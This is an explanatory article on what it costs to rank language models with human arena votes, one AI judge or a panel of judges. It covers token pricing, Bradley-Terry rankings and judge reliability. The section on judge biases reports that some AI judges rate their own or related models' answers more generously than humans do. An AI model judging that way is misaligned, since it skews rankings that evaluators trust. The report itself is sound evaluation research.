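# What it costs to evaluate language models with human votes, one AI judge or many

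## Three ways to judge open-ended answers, and what each one has to pay for

A large language model is a program that writes an answer to whatever prompt a user gives it. Researchers, buyers and the companies that build these models compare them on leaderboards, which rank models by how well they answer. When a question has one right answer, a short script can check whether the model gave it, for example by choosing option B. Many requests have no single right answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test set, MT-Bench, in which one task asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE score an answer by its overlap with a reference text, so they are poorly suited to a task that many different posts could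 satisfy.

Tests with an answer key also miss differences that readers notice. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, which was trained only to continue text, with Vicuna-13B, which they had made by training LLaMA further on chat conversations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the two scored 47.0 and 52.1. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave their MT-Bench answers 2.61 and 6.39 out of 10.

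In a human arena, people put their own prompts to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In a single-judge benchmark, one language model judges all the answers to a fixed set of questions. In a judge panel, several language models judge the same answers and the evaluator combines their verdicts. All three need answers and judgments, but they differ in how many of each they need and who gets paid for them.

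### One judgment from start to finish

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known site for comparing models by human vote, now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows two models' answers side by side without naming the models. She votes for one answer, "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until she can decide. The site had gathered about 240,000 votes by January 2024. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names right after the vote, and only votes cast before the names appear count toward the ranking.

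In a single-judge benchmark, the model under test answers questions from a stored list, and the evaluator saves the answers. For each answer, a script sends the judge one prompt containing the question, the answer and grading instructions, and the judge returns a verdict, usually with a short explanation. That request is one judge call. Because the answers are saved, the evaluator can have a different judge grade them a year later without rerunning the ranked models.

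A panel works from the same stored answers, but the script sends each answer to several judges, who don't see one another's verdicts. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) used three small models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They took the majority verdict for right-or-wrong questions and the average for scores from 1 to 5, because three judges often leave no clear majority on such a scale. The three judges together cost less than one GPT-4 Turbo judge. In a variant called peer judging, the models on the leaderboard also serve as the judges.

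### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A judge can score a single answer or pick the better of two. Arenas use comparison. Chiang and colleagues point out that a site with many users can hardly get them all to grade on the same scale, but anyone can say which of two answers she prefers.

A language model can score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. Scoring takes one judgment per answer. Comparing every model with every other takes one judgment per pair on each question, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. For example, 64 models form 2,016 pairs, and a 65th adds 64 more. Many benchmarks avoid this growth by storing one reference model's answer to each question as a baseline answer and having the judge compare every other model's answer with it. This takes about one comparison per answer.

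Zheng and colleagues warn that scoring answers one at a time may miss small differences between two good answers, and that scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the evaluator changes judges. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods with the same number of judge calls and checked the resulting rankings against Chatbot Arena's. Strong judges did slightly better when they scored single answers, while weaker judges did considerably better when they compared two. An evaluator using a cheap judge therefore has a reason to choose comparison, although each comparison puts two answers into the prompt instead of one.

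### From comparisons to a ranking

Comparisons leave the evaluator with a pile of wins and losses between pairs. The usual way to turn them into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor a single number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

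Two models of equal strength each have a one-half probability of winning a comparison. Only the difference between strengths matters, so the evaluator can set any one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it.

Suppose A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with B, B wins 60 of 100 with C, and A and C are never compared. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a difference in strength of ln 3 = 1.099, and odds of 1.5 to 1 to a difference of ln 1.5 = 0.405. If C's strength is set to zero, B's is 0.405 and A's is 1.504. The formula then predicts that A would beat C with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.504)), or about 0.82. An arena with 64 models can therefore rank them all without collecting votes on each of the 2,016 pairs. Real tallies never fit together this neatly, so ranking software searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. This method assumes that one number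 per model is enough, so it can't represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

Leaderboards usually report models' strengths on the scale used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. In a typical result from *DSArena* (2026), an arena for models that do data analysis, Claude Opus 5 led the runner-up by 133.1 points after 2,038 votes. That lead means odds of about 2.15 to 1, or 68 wins in 100. The 95% confidence interval ran from 72.5 to 195.6 points, so the true odds could plausibly be between about 1.5 to 1 and 3.1 to 1, and narrowing that range would take more votes.

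### Tokens, and the two parts of every bill

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, the unit of text that a model processes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Input tokens are the text a customer sends to the model, and output tokens are the text the model writes. OpenAI's price list of September 2026 has gpt-6-astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the much smaller gpt-6-luna at $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. For all three models, output costs five times as much as input. Many models also write hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and OpenAI bills those tokens as output.

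A plausible judge call has 1,200 input tokens (300 for grading instructions, 100 for the question and 400 for each of two answers) and a verdict of 200 output tokens. With gpt-6-astra as the judge, the input costs 1.2 cents and the output 1.0 cent, for a total of 2.2 cents. The same call costs a hundredth of that with gpt-6-luna. If gpt-6-astra first reasons for 2,000 hidden tokens, the total rises to 12.2 cents, more than five times what an evaluator would budget from the length of the visible verdict.

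Every total in the comparisons that follow includes a generation cost, for having the evaluated models write their answers, and a judging cost, for getting those answers judged. When a language model is the judge, each answer adds to both costs, first as output tokens from the model that writes it and then as input tokens in every judge call that includes it.

The cost of an evaluation depends mainly on the number of models on the leaderboard (n), the number of questions (k) and the number of judges (J). The running example is a leaderboard with n = 64 and k = 100, so its models write 6,400 answers, and a 65th model adds 100. A panel of five outside judges reads the same 6,400 answers that a single judge would, so increasing J raises the judging cost but does not change the generation cost. An arena has no k, because visitors bring their own prompts. Each vote needs two new answers (averaging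 269 tokens each in the Chatbot Arena data of January 2024), so the generation cost grows with the number of votes, although the voters are unpaid.

### Biases that evaluators pay to cancel

Language models used as judges have some well-documented biases. A judge with position bias favors an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, often first. One with length bias, or verbosity bias, favors the longer answer even when the extra words add nothing. One with own-style bias, or self-preference, favors answers written by itself or a closely related model.

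In 2023, the order and length of answers had large effects on AI judges' verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65.0% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 23.8%. They also padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list that the answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 8.7%. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to establish whether judges favor their own answers. Verga and colleagues later found signs of self-preference on a set of multi-step questions. When a model on their panel of judges was itself being graded, it marked its own answers more generously, relative to human graders, than the other judges did.

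Newer judges have improved unevenly. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five of them pairs of identical answers and found a net lean toward either position of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, still found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they reversed the order of the answers. The two findings are compatible because a judge's flips can go in both directions and leave almost no net lean. Length bias now depends on the model. Soumik measured +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter answer. The largest effect in that study was a preference for formatting, which gets less attention. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the same content with headings and bullet points to plain prose, by 0.40 to 0.76. In a small sample, two human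 readers chose the formatted version 57% of the time.

Voters in an arena may be swayed by presentation too. The ranking code that LMArena (Arena's earlier name) released includes an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that adjusts for style without extra votes. The standard remedies for AI judges require extra calls. An order swap doubles the calls by having the judge compare each pair twice, with the answers reversed the second time. Under the strict rule, an answer wins only if it wins both times. Adding judges from other companies dilutes any one model's preference for its own style, but each one added requires another full set of calls.

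Extra judges are worth their price only if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine provided about as much information as two independent judges would. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%.

### How closely AI judges match people

The case for using a language model as a judge goes back to the MT-Bench study, in which Zheng and colleagues had six models answer 80 two-part questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter on 85% of first-turn comparisons, and two human voters agreed with each other on 81%. On a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4's agreement rate was 87%. These results are the source of the often-repeated claim that AI judges agree with people more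 than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other.

Including ties, and treating verdicts that flipped with the order of the answers as ties, lowered agreement to 66% between GPT-4 and a human and 63% between two humans. Guessing would give 33%. Recent judges are not clearly better. Soumik's best configuration reached 71.0% agreement on 400 MT-Bench comparisons with ties counted, and the best judge that Yang and colleagues tried matched 74.2% of a sample of nearly 2,000 Arena votes.

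Whether a judge matches people also varies by dataset. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On PandaLM, a set of general comparisons, the best judge scored 0.753 and humans 0.920. On a set of technical questions, it scored 0.620 and humans 0.562. Results that put a judge ahead of people need careful reading. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-4 scored 0.63 and human raters 0.40, but GPT-4 was compared with the raters' pooled label, while the raters were compared with one another. Pooling removes much of the noise in individual opinions, so GPT-4 had the easier target. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with individual voters, so this objection does not apply to their figures, but it does apply to some later claims that a judge beats people.

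The most important qualification for cost is that AI judges agree with people less often when the models being compared are close in quality. In the 2023 data, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs far apart. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern across whole leaderboards. Automatic rankings can correlate with Chatbot Arena's at around 0.95, but the match gets much worse among models of similar strength. A single inexpensive judge will therefore probably place the 65th model correctly if it is much better or worse than its rivals, but the judge is least reliable when several models are nearly equal, which is when the ranking most depends on accurate judgments.

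## Deciding what to count before comparing costs

Before comparing the costs of two designs, an evaluator has to decide what to count. A single benchmark can cost 2.4 cents for one judgment, $2.40 for all the judgments on one new model, $5.00 for those judgments plus the model's answers, or $320 for the whole leaderboard.

### The running example in tokens

All four figures come from the running example, in which a 65th model joins a leaderboard of 64 models and 100 questions. Each question is 100 tokens long and each answer is 500. The judge compares each new answer with a baseline answer from a reference model outside the 64. Its 1,400-token input consists of the question, the two answers and 300 tokens of grading instructions, and it writes a 200-token verdict.

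| Work for the 65th model | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers 100 questions | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| One judge compares each answer with the baseline once | 140,000 | 20,000 |
| The same judge does so with an order swap | 280,000 | 40,000 |

If the 65th model costs as much as gpt-6-astra ($10 and $50 per million tokens), its answers cost $2.60. With gpt-6-astra as the judge and no order swap, the judgments cost $2.40. The lengths are assumptions, and anyone with real transcripts can replace them with measured ones.

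### The unit

An evaluator can count judgments, tokens, dollars or hours. Judgments are the easiest to count, and counting them works well for comparing two designs that use the same judge, but it is misleading when the judges differ. Evaluating the 65th model takes 100 judgments with either gpt-6-astra or gpt-6-luna, but those judgments cost $2.40 with the first and 2.4 cents with the second.

Token counts track the price more closely, provided the evaluator counts input and output separately. Output makes up an eighth of the judge's 160,000 tokens but about 42% of its price. Hours matter mainly when people do the judging. A script can send all 100 judge calls at once, whereas, according to *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024), a stable arena score takes thousands of votes and several days.

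Whether a price is falling can depend on the unit chosen. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and measured price changes in the same market in three ways. Prices fell by about 10% a year when Zhu followed the same models over time, as statistical agencies do for software, and by about half when Zhu held model quality constant. The price of a completed task did not fall, because with reasoning models, token use rose faster than token prices fell.

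The safest record lists the number of judgments, the input and output tokens they used, and the dollar cost, so that a reader can recalculate the cost from the judgment and token counts.

### Whether to include generation

If the 65th model costs as much as gpt-6-astra and the judge is the much cheaper gpt-6-luna, generation costs $2.60 and judging costs 2.4 cents. Counting only the judging then understates the total more than a hundredfold. If the 65th model instead costs as much as gpt-6-luna and gpt-6-astra is the judge, generation costs 2.6 cents and judging costs $2.40, so leaving out generation hardly changes the total.

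The cost of writing the answers is easy to overlook. Arize's *LLM evaluation costs*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, multiplies the size of the dataset by the number of systems, the number of evaluator runs and the cost per evaluation, with no separate term for writing the answers. For the 65th model, this formula gives 100 × 1 × 1 × $0.024, or $2.40.

The opposite mistake is to count generation more than once. Generating the answers costs $2.60, and five judges priced like gpt-6-astra add $12.00, for a total of $14.60. Multiplying the single-judge total of $5.00 by five gives $25.00, which wrongly counts the cost of generation five times.

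An evaluator choosing between two judges for existing answers can leave out the cost of generating those answers, but a comparison with an arena has to include generation costs because every arena vote needs two new answers.

### One more model or the whole leaderboard

A company with one new model to test needs the marginal cost, which is $5.00 for adding the 65th model. A laboratory starting a leaderboard needs the cost of ranking all its models from scratch. For the first 64, that is 64 times as much, or $320, if they all cost as much as gpt-6-astra.

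Mixing the cost of setup with the cost of adding a model can hide a large difference between designs. Comparing every pair of the 64 models on every question takes 201,600 judge calls, or $4,838 with gpt-6-astra as the judge. Comparing each model only with a baseline takes 6,400 calls, or $153.60, so the all-pairs design costs 31.5 times as much to set up. Adding a 65th model takes 6,400 calls in the all-pairs design and 100 in the baseline design, which makes the all-pairs design 64 times as expensive for each added model at that size.

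The *marginal* cost of the all-pairs design and the *leaderboard* cost of the baseline design are both $153.60, so an evaluator who compares these two figures will conclude that the designs cost the same.

### Cash cost or resource cost

Arena voters are unpaid, so their votes have no cash cost to the site. Ni and colleagues estimated the resource cost by pricing each vote at $0.05, which they took as the going rate on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They arrived at about $2,936 to rank one model, which implies roughly 58,700 votes. An author can make an arena look cheap or expensive by choosing which of these costs to quote, and the comparison is wrong if it uses a different kind of cost for the arena's rival.

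For judge calls, too, the price the buyer pays is separate from the amount of computing used, though the difference is harder to see. Companies that sell model access own or rent the specialised chips, called GPUs, that run the models. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell during 2026 while GPU rental prices rose. He attributes part of the fall to cheaper models that anyone can download and part to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A judge call can therefore get cheaper for the buyer without using less computing.

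Some price cuts reflect lower running costs. Anthropic priced Claude Opus 5.5 20% below Opus 5 for input and output, explaining that the new model takes less computing to run. An outsider usually can't tell how much of a cut comes from efficiency and how much from competition.

Free access is the extreme case. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run benchmarks on many models. They excluded every model with a listed price of zero because they took that price to be a promotional offer. An evaluator with donated credits also pays nothing. That figure is useful for her own budget, but another laboratory that copies her design will have to pay.

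### The date of the prices

*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the companies' price changes between June and September 2026. The last column below shows what the same work, one judge's 100 comparisons for the 65th model, would cost at some of those prices.

| Date in 2026 | Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | Judging cost |
|---|---|---|---|
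| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 / $6.00 | 26 cents |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | 5.2 cents |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 2.4 cents |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 / $30.00 | $1.30 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 / $20.00 | 96 cents |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 / $10.00 | 48 cents |

The cost of using OpenAI's small model fell almost elevenfold in three months. A report that put judging at "26 cents per model" in June was badly out of date by the end of July. If it also gave the token counts, 140,000 input and 20,000 output, readers could work out the new cost themselves.

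Percentages in price announcements are a poor substitute for this calculation. OpenAI described the August change to GPT-5.6 Sol as a three-month price cut of about 20%. The input price fell by a fifth, but the output price fell by a third, so the judging cost in the example fell by 26%.

### How fast prices fall, and for whom

Estimates of the long-run price trend vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has published several. Its first analysis, which used prices up to early 2025, tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given benchmark score. That price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The analysis left out reasoning models, which write so many tokens that their price per token is a poor guide to the price of an answer.

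Gundlach and colleagues included those models by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. They found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The uncertainty is considerable. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, they estimated that the cost fell by a factor of 5.3, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5.

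The newest estimate comes from Epoch AI's Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, they found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Reaching 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 66% a quarter, and the rate slows to 32% two years later.

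These rates apply only to evaluators willing to change judges. Someone who keeps the same judge gets something closer to the 10% a year that Zhu found for unchanged models. In their 2024–2025 data, Gundlach and colleagues found just one proprietary model whose price changed after release. The price cuts to GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 departed from that pattern, and an evaluator shouldn't budget for another. Switching judges saves much more, but the new judge may give different verdicts. It is also unclear whether good judging has become cheaper as fast as good exam scores, since none of Roodman and Bye's five benchmarks tests how well a model judges open-ended answers.

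Market-wide price indexes are even less suitable for updating an old bill. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) describes one index that fell 54% between late May and October 2026 and another that fell 48% from its peak in late February. Both reflect what customers bought. They fell partly because companies cut prices, and partly because customers moved to cheaper models and sent more text that the provider had already stored. Other customers' switching doesn't lower costs for an evaluator who keeps the same judge.

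### Why a dollar figure needs a token count

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) shows that token counts and dollar costs can change by very different amounts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold, because each token from the newer model cost nearly three times as much.

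Readers need both the dollar figures and the token counts to work out what the same evaluation would cost at next year's prices. They would miss most of the improvement in efficiency if they saw only the dollar figures, and would expect a saving three times too large if they saw only the token counts.

Falling prices haven't made evaluation cheap, either. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose over the period they studied, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. The cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Some models cost thousands of dollars to test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks. Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish prices and resource use alongside scores.

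An evaluator who always picks the newest and strongest judge is therefore on a rising curve, even though last year's quality keeps getting cheaper.

### Batch and caching discounts

The prices so far are for calls that the provider answers immediately. If a provider charged half price for calls that could wait, the 65th model's judging cost would fall from $2.40 to $1.20. An evaluator who applies such a discount to one design has to apply it to every design that could use it. A benchmark can wait overnight for its verdicts, and usually for its answers too, but an arena couldn't use the discount because its visitors are waiting for the answers.

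With caching, the provider stores the opening of a prompt and charges less when the next prompt starts the same way. According to Woolf's list, reading stored text with gpt-6-astra costs $1 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal input price. In the running example, only the 300 tokens of grading instructions repeat from call to call, and they account for 30,000 of the judge's 140,000 input tokens. Caching would therefore save at most 27 cents of the $2.40, and only if the provider stores passages that short.

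The discount matters much more for other kinds of work, such as coding. Woolf estimates that stored text accounts for 96–99% of token spending when models work as coding agents, because every step sends the whole conversation again. He also estimates that coding with the model became 70–75% cheaper when Anthropic cut the price of reading stored text by 75% between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The same cut would have lowered the cost of the judge in the running example by about 1%.

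Benchmark cost estimates have to allow for this difference. Gundlach and colleagues left stored tokens out of their GPQA Diamond costs, where they were few and cheap, but included them for SWE-bench Verified, where they made up a significant part of the total.

### Multipliers that a simple count misses

The $2.40 figure is based on one call per question and no hidden reasoning. The next table adds other things a careful evaluation may involve, using gpt-6-astra's prices throughout and assuming 2,000 hidden reasoning tokens wherever a model reasons.

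| Item | Adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 judge calls with short verdicts | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| Order swap | $2.40 | $4.80 |
| Hidden reasoning in all 200 judge calls | $20.00 | $24.80 |
| The 65th model's 100 answers | $2.60 | $27.40 |
| Hidden reasoning before each answer | $10.00 | $37.40 |

Reasoning accounts for $30 of the $37.40. An evaluator can estimate it from a trial run of ten questions.

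Retries add less to the cost. If one judge call in 20 returns an unusable answer and the script repeats it, the judging cost rises by 5%, or $1.24 here.

Repeated runs can add far more. Epoch AI runs many of its benchmarks 8 to 16 times per model to average out chance, and Gundlach and colleagues divided Epoch's token counts by the number of runs to price a single run. That price is the right one for comparing models, but an evaluator who does 16 runs pays 16 times as much. Scoring several criteria separately also multiplies the number of judge calls. In Arize's example, checking 10,000 answers for correctness takes 10,000 calls, and adding separate checks for policy and for whether each answer sticks to its sources raises the total to 30,000.

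Ties don't raise the cost of an evaluation, but they reduce the number of decisive verdicts it produces. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues reversed the answers, so judging 100 questions in both orders would give about 85 consistent verdicts. At gpt-6-astra's prices without reasoning, those 200 calls would cost $4.80, or nearly 6 cents per consistent verdict, compared with 2.4 cents per call. Some of those 85 may be ties too. Two designs with the same number of calls can therefore produce rankings of quite different precision.

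### Costs that come once

Before a benchmark can evaluate its first model, someone has to write the questions, generate the baseline answers and check the judge against people. Generating 100 baseline answers with the reference model costs $2.60 at gpt-6-astra's prices. The human work costs much more. If a question takes 15 minutes to write and the writer earns $40 an hour, 100 questions cost $1,000. If people compare 300 pairs of answers at three minutes each for the same wage, checking the judge costs another $600.

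The one-off costs in this illustration come to $1,602.60. Spread over 64 models, they add about $25 per model to the $5.00 spent on its answers and judgments. Spread over five models, they add about $320 each. A 65th model adds nothing to the one-off costs, but reporting only its marginal cost is misleading because its evaluation relies on that earlier spending. Charging the full sum to a small first leaderboard is just as misleading if dozens more models will join later.

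The cost of human votes depends heavily on the assumed wage. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 human votes to check GPT-4 as a judge. Those votes would cost $6,000 at the $2 per comparison assumed here, and $150 at Ni and colleagues' 5 cents.

A fixed set of questions also becomes less reliable after it has been public for a while, because new models may have been trained on it and then score higher than they should. An evaluator should therefore spread the cost of writing questions only over the models she expects to rank before replacing the questions.

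### When the judge disappears

A company can withdraw a model at any time, and a benchmark that used it as the judge can then no longer add comparable results. Mixing verdicts from the old judge and a new one would make some models look better only because a more generous judge graded them. Having the new judge grade every model on the leaderboard avoids this problem, and it adds no generation cost because the stored answers can be reused.

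Suppose 20 models join the original 64 before the judge becomes unavailable, and each newcomer costs $2.40 to judge. Grading all 84 again takes 8,400 calls, or $201.60 at the same prices, which is $10.08 per newcomer. Adding the initial $2.40 brings the cost of judging each newcomer to $12.48, about five times what the evaluator reported when they joined.

Judges with downloadable weights offer some protection, since the evaluator can keep a copy and pay to run it on rented GPUs. Relying on other companies to offer the model is riskier. Gundlach and colleagues found that the lowest available price of some older models rose, generally because cheap providers had stopped offering them.

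Falling prices make the rerun cheaper. If an equally good judge costs a thirteenth as much a year later, in line with Roodman and Bye's trend, the 8,400 calls would cost about $16. The new judge would still have to be checked against people, which would cost another $600 at the same wages.

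## Counting and pricing a human arena

An arena has no fixed list of questions, so its cost depends on how many votes the site collects. That number depends on the number of models, n, and the number of votes in which each model has to appear, v.

### How many votes a leaderboard needs

Every vote compares two models and counts toward the total of each. If each of n models has to appear in v votes, the arena needs

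total votes = n × v / 2

A leaderboard of 64 models with 8,000 votes per model needs 256,000 votes, because each vote compares two models. Doubling the number of models doubles the votes needed.

The number of votes grows only in proportion to the number of models because the Bradley-Terry model can rank two models that were never compared directly. Requiring a fixed number of votes on every pair would take far more votes on a long leaderboard. With 64 models, the two approaches need the same total, since 256,000 votes spread evenly over 2,016 pairs give each pair 127. But Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard of November 22, which form 90,951 pairs. They would need about 11.6 million votes at 127 per pair, compared with 1.7 million at 8,000 per model, or about 19 per pair.

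In a simulation, Chiang and colleagues held the number of votes fixed and added models, and the confidence intervals around the models' strengths widened. This supports the idea that an arena needs more votes as it adds models.

The value of v depends on how precise the ranking has to be. In August 2026, one leading model on Arena had 4,273 votes and a margin of error of ±10 points, while another had 84,375 votes and a margin of ±3. Ranking models of nearly equal strength can therefore take many more than 8,000 votes each. The running example uses 8,000 because that was the average per model on Chatbot Arena in January 2024.

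Adding a 65th model takes 8,000 votes, although the average for the first 64 was only 4,000 per model. The new model has to appear in all 8,000, and the other place in each vote goes to a model that already has enough. This gives each of the 64 older models another 125 votes on average. An evaluator who divides an arena's total votes by its number of models will therefore get only half the number of votes needed to add another model.

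### Counting one vote for two models

Each vote in Chatbot Arena compares two models, so it counts toward both. By January 21, 2024, the site had collected 243,329 votes on 50 models, an average of about 9,700 per model. It is easy to get half that number, about 4,900, by dividing the votes by the models and forgetting that each vote counts twice.

Chiang and colleagues report an average of 8,000 votes per model. They must have counted each vote for both models, because counting each vote once would give at most 4,900. Counting votes for both models would give 9,700, so they may have filtered out some votes or included slightly more models.

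Someone who budgets from the 8,000 figure and reads it as total votes divided by the number of models will plan on 512,000 votes for a 64-model leaderboard, twice as many as it needs.

### From votes to days

In the months before January 2024, Chatbot Arena received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day. At that rate, collecting 256,000 votes would take 128 to 256 days.

How quickly a 65th model collects its 8,000 votes depends on how often the site shows it. If it appeared in every comparison, it would take four to eight days. If the site drew pairs at random, the model would appear in only 2 of every 65 comparisons and would take 130 to 260 days. Arenas therefore don't choose pairs at random, and choosing them well is one of the main ways to reduce the number of votes needed.

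Arena now collects votes much faster. Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026) gives the text leaderboard's total on April 11, 2026 as 5,781,909 votes. On November 22 the total was 9,241,799, an increase of about 15,400 a day. At that rate, a site could rank the 64 models of the running example in 17 days. It could collect 8,000 votes on a new model in about half a day if it showed that model in every comparison. With random pairing among all 427 listed models, the new model would get about 72 votes a day and take 111 days to reach 8,000. The actual time would be shorter because Arena retires old models, but a longer leaderboard still offsets much of the gain from heavier traffic.

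Collecting votes is harder for an evaluator without an audience. The first 243,329 votes came from about 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 each. At that rate, 8,000 votes would take about 3,000 visitors, and the 256,000 votes needed to rank all 64 models would take about 95,000. If 50 employees each cast ten votes per working day, a company would collect 8,000 votes in 16 working days and 256,000 in 512 working days, or roughly two years.

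### Two new answers for every vote

Each vote needs two new answers, so 8,000 votes need 16,000 answers. At 500 tokens each, those answers total 8 million output tokens, compared with 50,000 for the 65th model's answers to 100 fixed questions.

The next table shows both totals, assuming that every model is priced like gpt-6-astra and every prompt is 100 tokens long. The last column is based on a visitor spending one minute reading and voting.

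| Work | Votes | New answers | Output tokens | Generation cost | Voters' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the 65th model | 8,000 | 16,000 | 8 million | $416 | 133 hours |
| Rank the first 64 models | 256,000 | 512,000 | 256 million | $13,312 | 4,267 hours |

Generating answers to 100 fixed questions costs $2.60 for the 65th model and $166.40 for the first 64 combined. Generating answers for the arena costs 160 times as much for the 65th model and 80 times as much for the first 64. The ratio is twice as high for the 65th model because each vote on it also requires a new answer from an older model, whose stored answers a benchmark could reuse.

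The assumed lengths are reasonable, though the real data differ a little. Prompts in the early Chatbot Arena data averaged 95 tokens, almost exactly as in the example. Answers averaged 269 tokens, not 500, but visitors often asked a follow-up question, so conversations averaged 1.3 turns. At those averages, 8,000 votes require about 5.6 million output tokens.

Today's models may cost more per answer than the example allows, because many reason before they write. Arena publishes a median cost per task for the leading models on its text leaderboard. In November 2026 it was 1 cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 5 cents for the top-ranked Gemini 4 Carbon, 24 cents for Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting and 46 cents for Fable 5.1. If a task corresponds to one answer, a newcomer's 8,000 answers would cost roughly $80, $400, $1,920 and $3,680 respectively, not counting the opponents' answers. The true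 totals are probably higher, since a few very long answers raise the average without moving the median.

Most pairs of answers never get a vote, but all these figures also assume that every pair does. In April 2025, Arena had served tens of millions of pairs and collected just over 3 million votes. In June 2026 it reported more than 700 million conversations and more than 82 million votes, or about 8.5 conversations per vote. Some of those conversations were ordinary chats with a single model, which never lead to a vote. If all of them had been comparisons, the answers needed to collect 8,000 votes would cost about $3,500 at the running example's prices instead of $416.

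The site also has to throw some votes away, and it pays for the answers behind bad votes whether or not it catches them. Chatbot Arena filtered out conversations that revealed a model's name, and its moderation software flagged 3% of requests as unsafe. Chiang and colleagues tried a statistical test for visitors who vote carelessly or type nonsense on 25 such visitors and 25 normal ones. At the stricter of two settings, the test correctly flagged 13 of the 25 abnormal visitors, missed the other 12, and wrongly flagged one normal visitor.

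### Checking the $2,936 estimate

In 2024, Ni and colleagues estimated that evaluating a model with human votes cost $2,936, using GPT-3.5-Turbo-0125 as their example. They estimated the tokens used from the model's number of votes on the leaderboard, doubled them because each vote involves two models, and added 5 cents per vote. They used the result to argue that MixEval, their own benchmark with an answer key, was a much cheaper way to get a similar ranking.

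Doubling the tokens was correct but hardly affects the total. GPT-3.5-Turbo-0125 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens at the time. With prompts and answers of average length for Chatbot Arena, two answers cost about a tenth of a cent. Generation accounts for about $50 of the $2,936, and the rest corresponds to about 57,700 votes.

The calculation appears to price the opponents' answers as if GPT-3.5 had written them too, though many opponents were more expensive. Even if all of them had been GPT-4 Turbo, at $10 and $30 per million tokens, their answers would have cost about $520 instead of $26, raising the estimate by only 17%.

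The number of votes affects the estimate far more. GPT-3.5-Turbo-0125 had accumulated 57,700 votes because it was popular, not because it needed that many for a usable rank. With 8,000 votes and everything else unchanged, the estimate falls to about $407.

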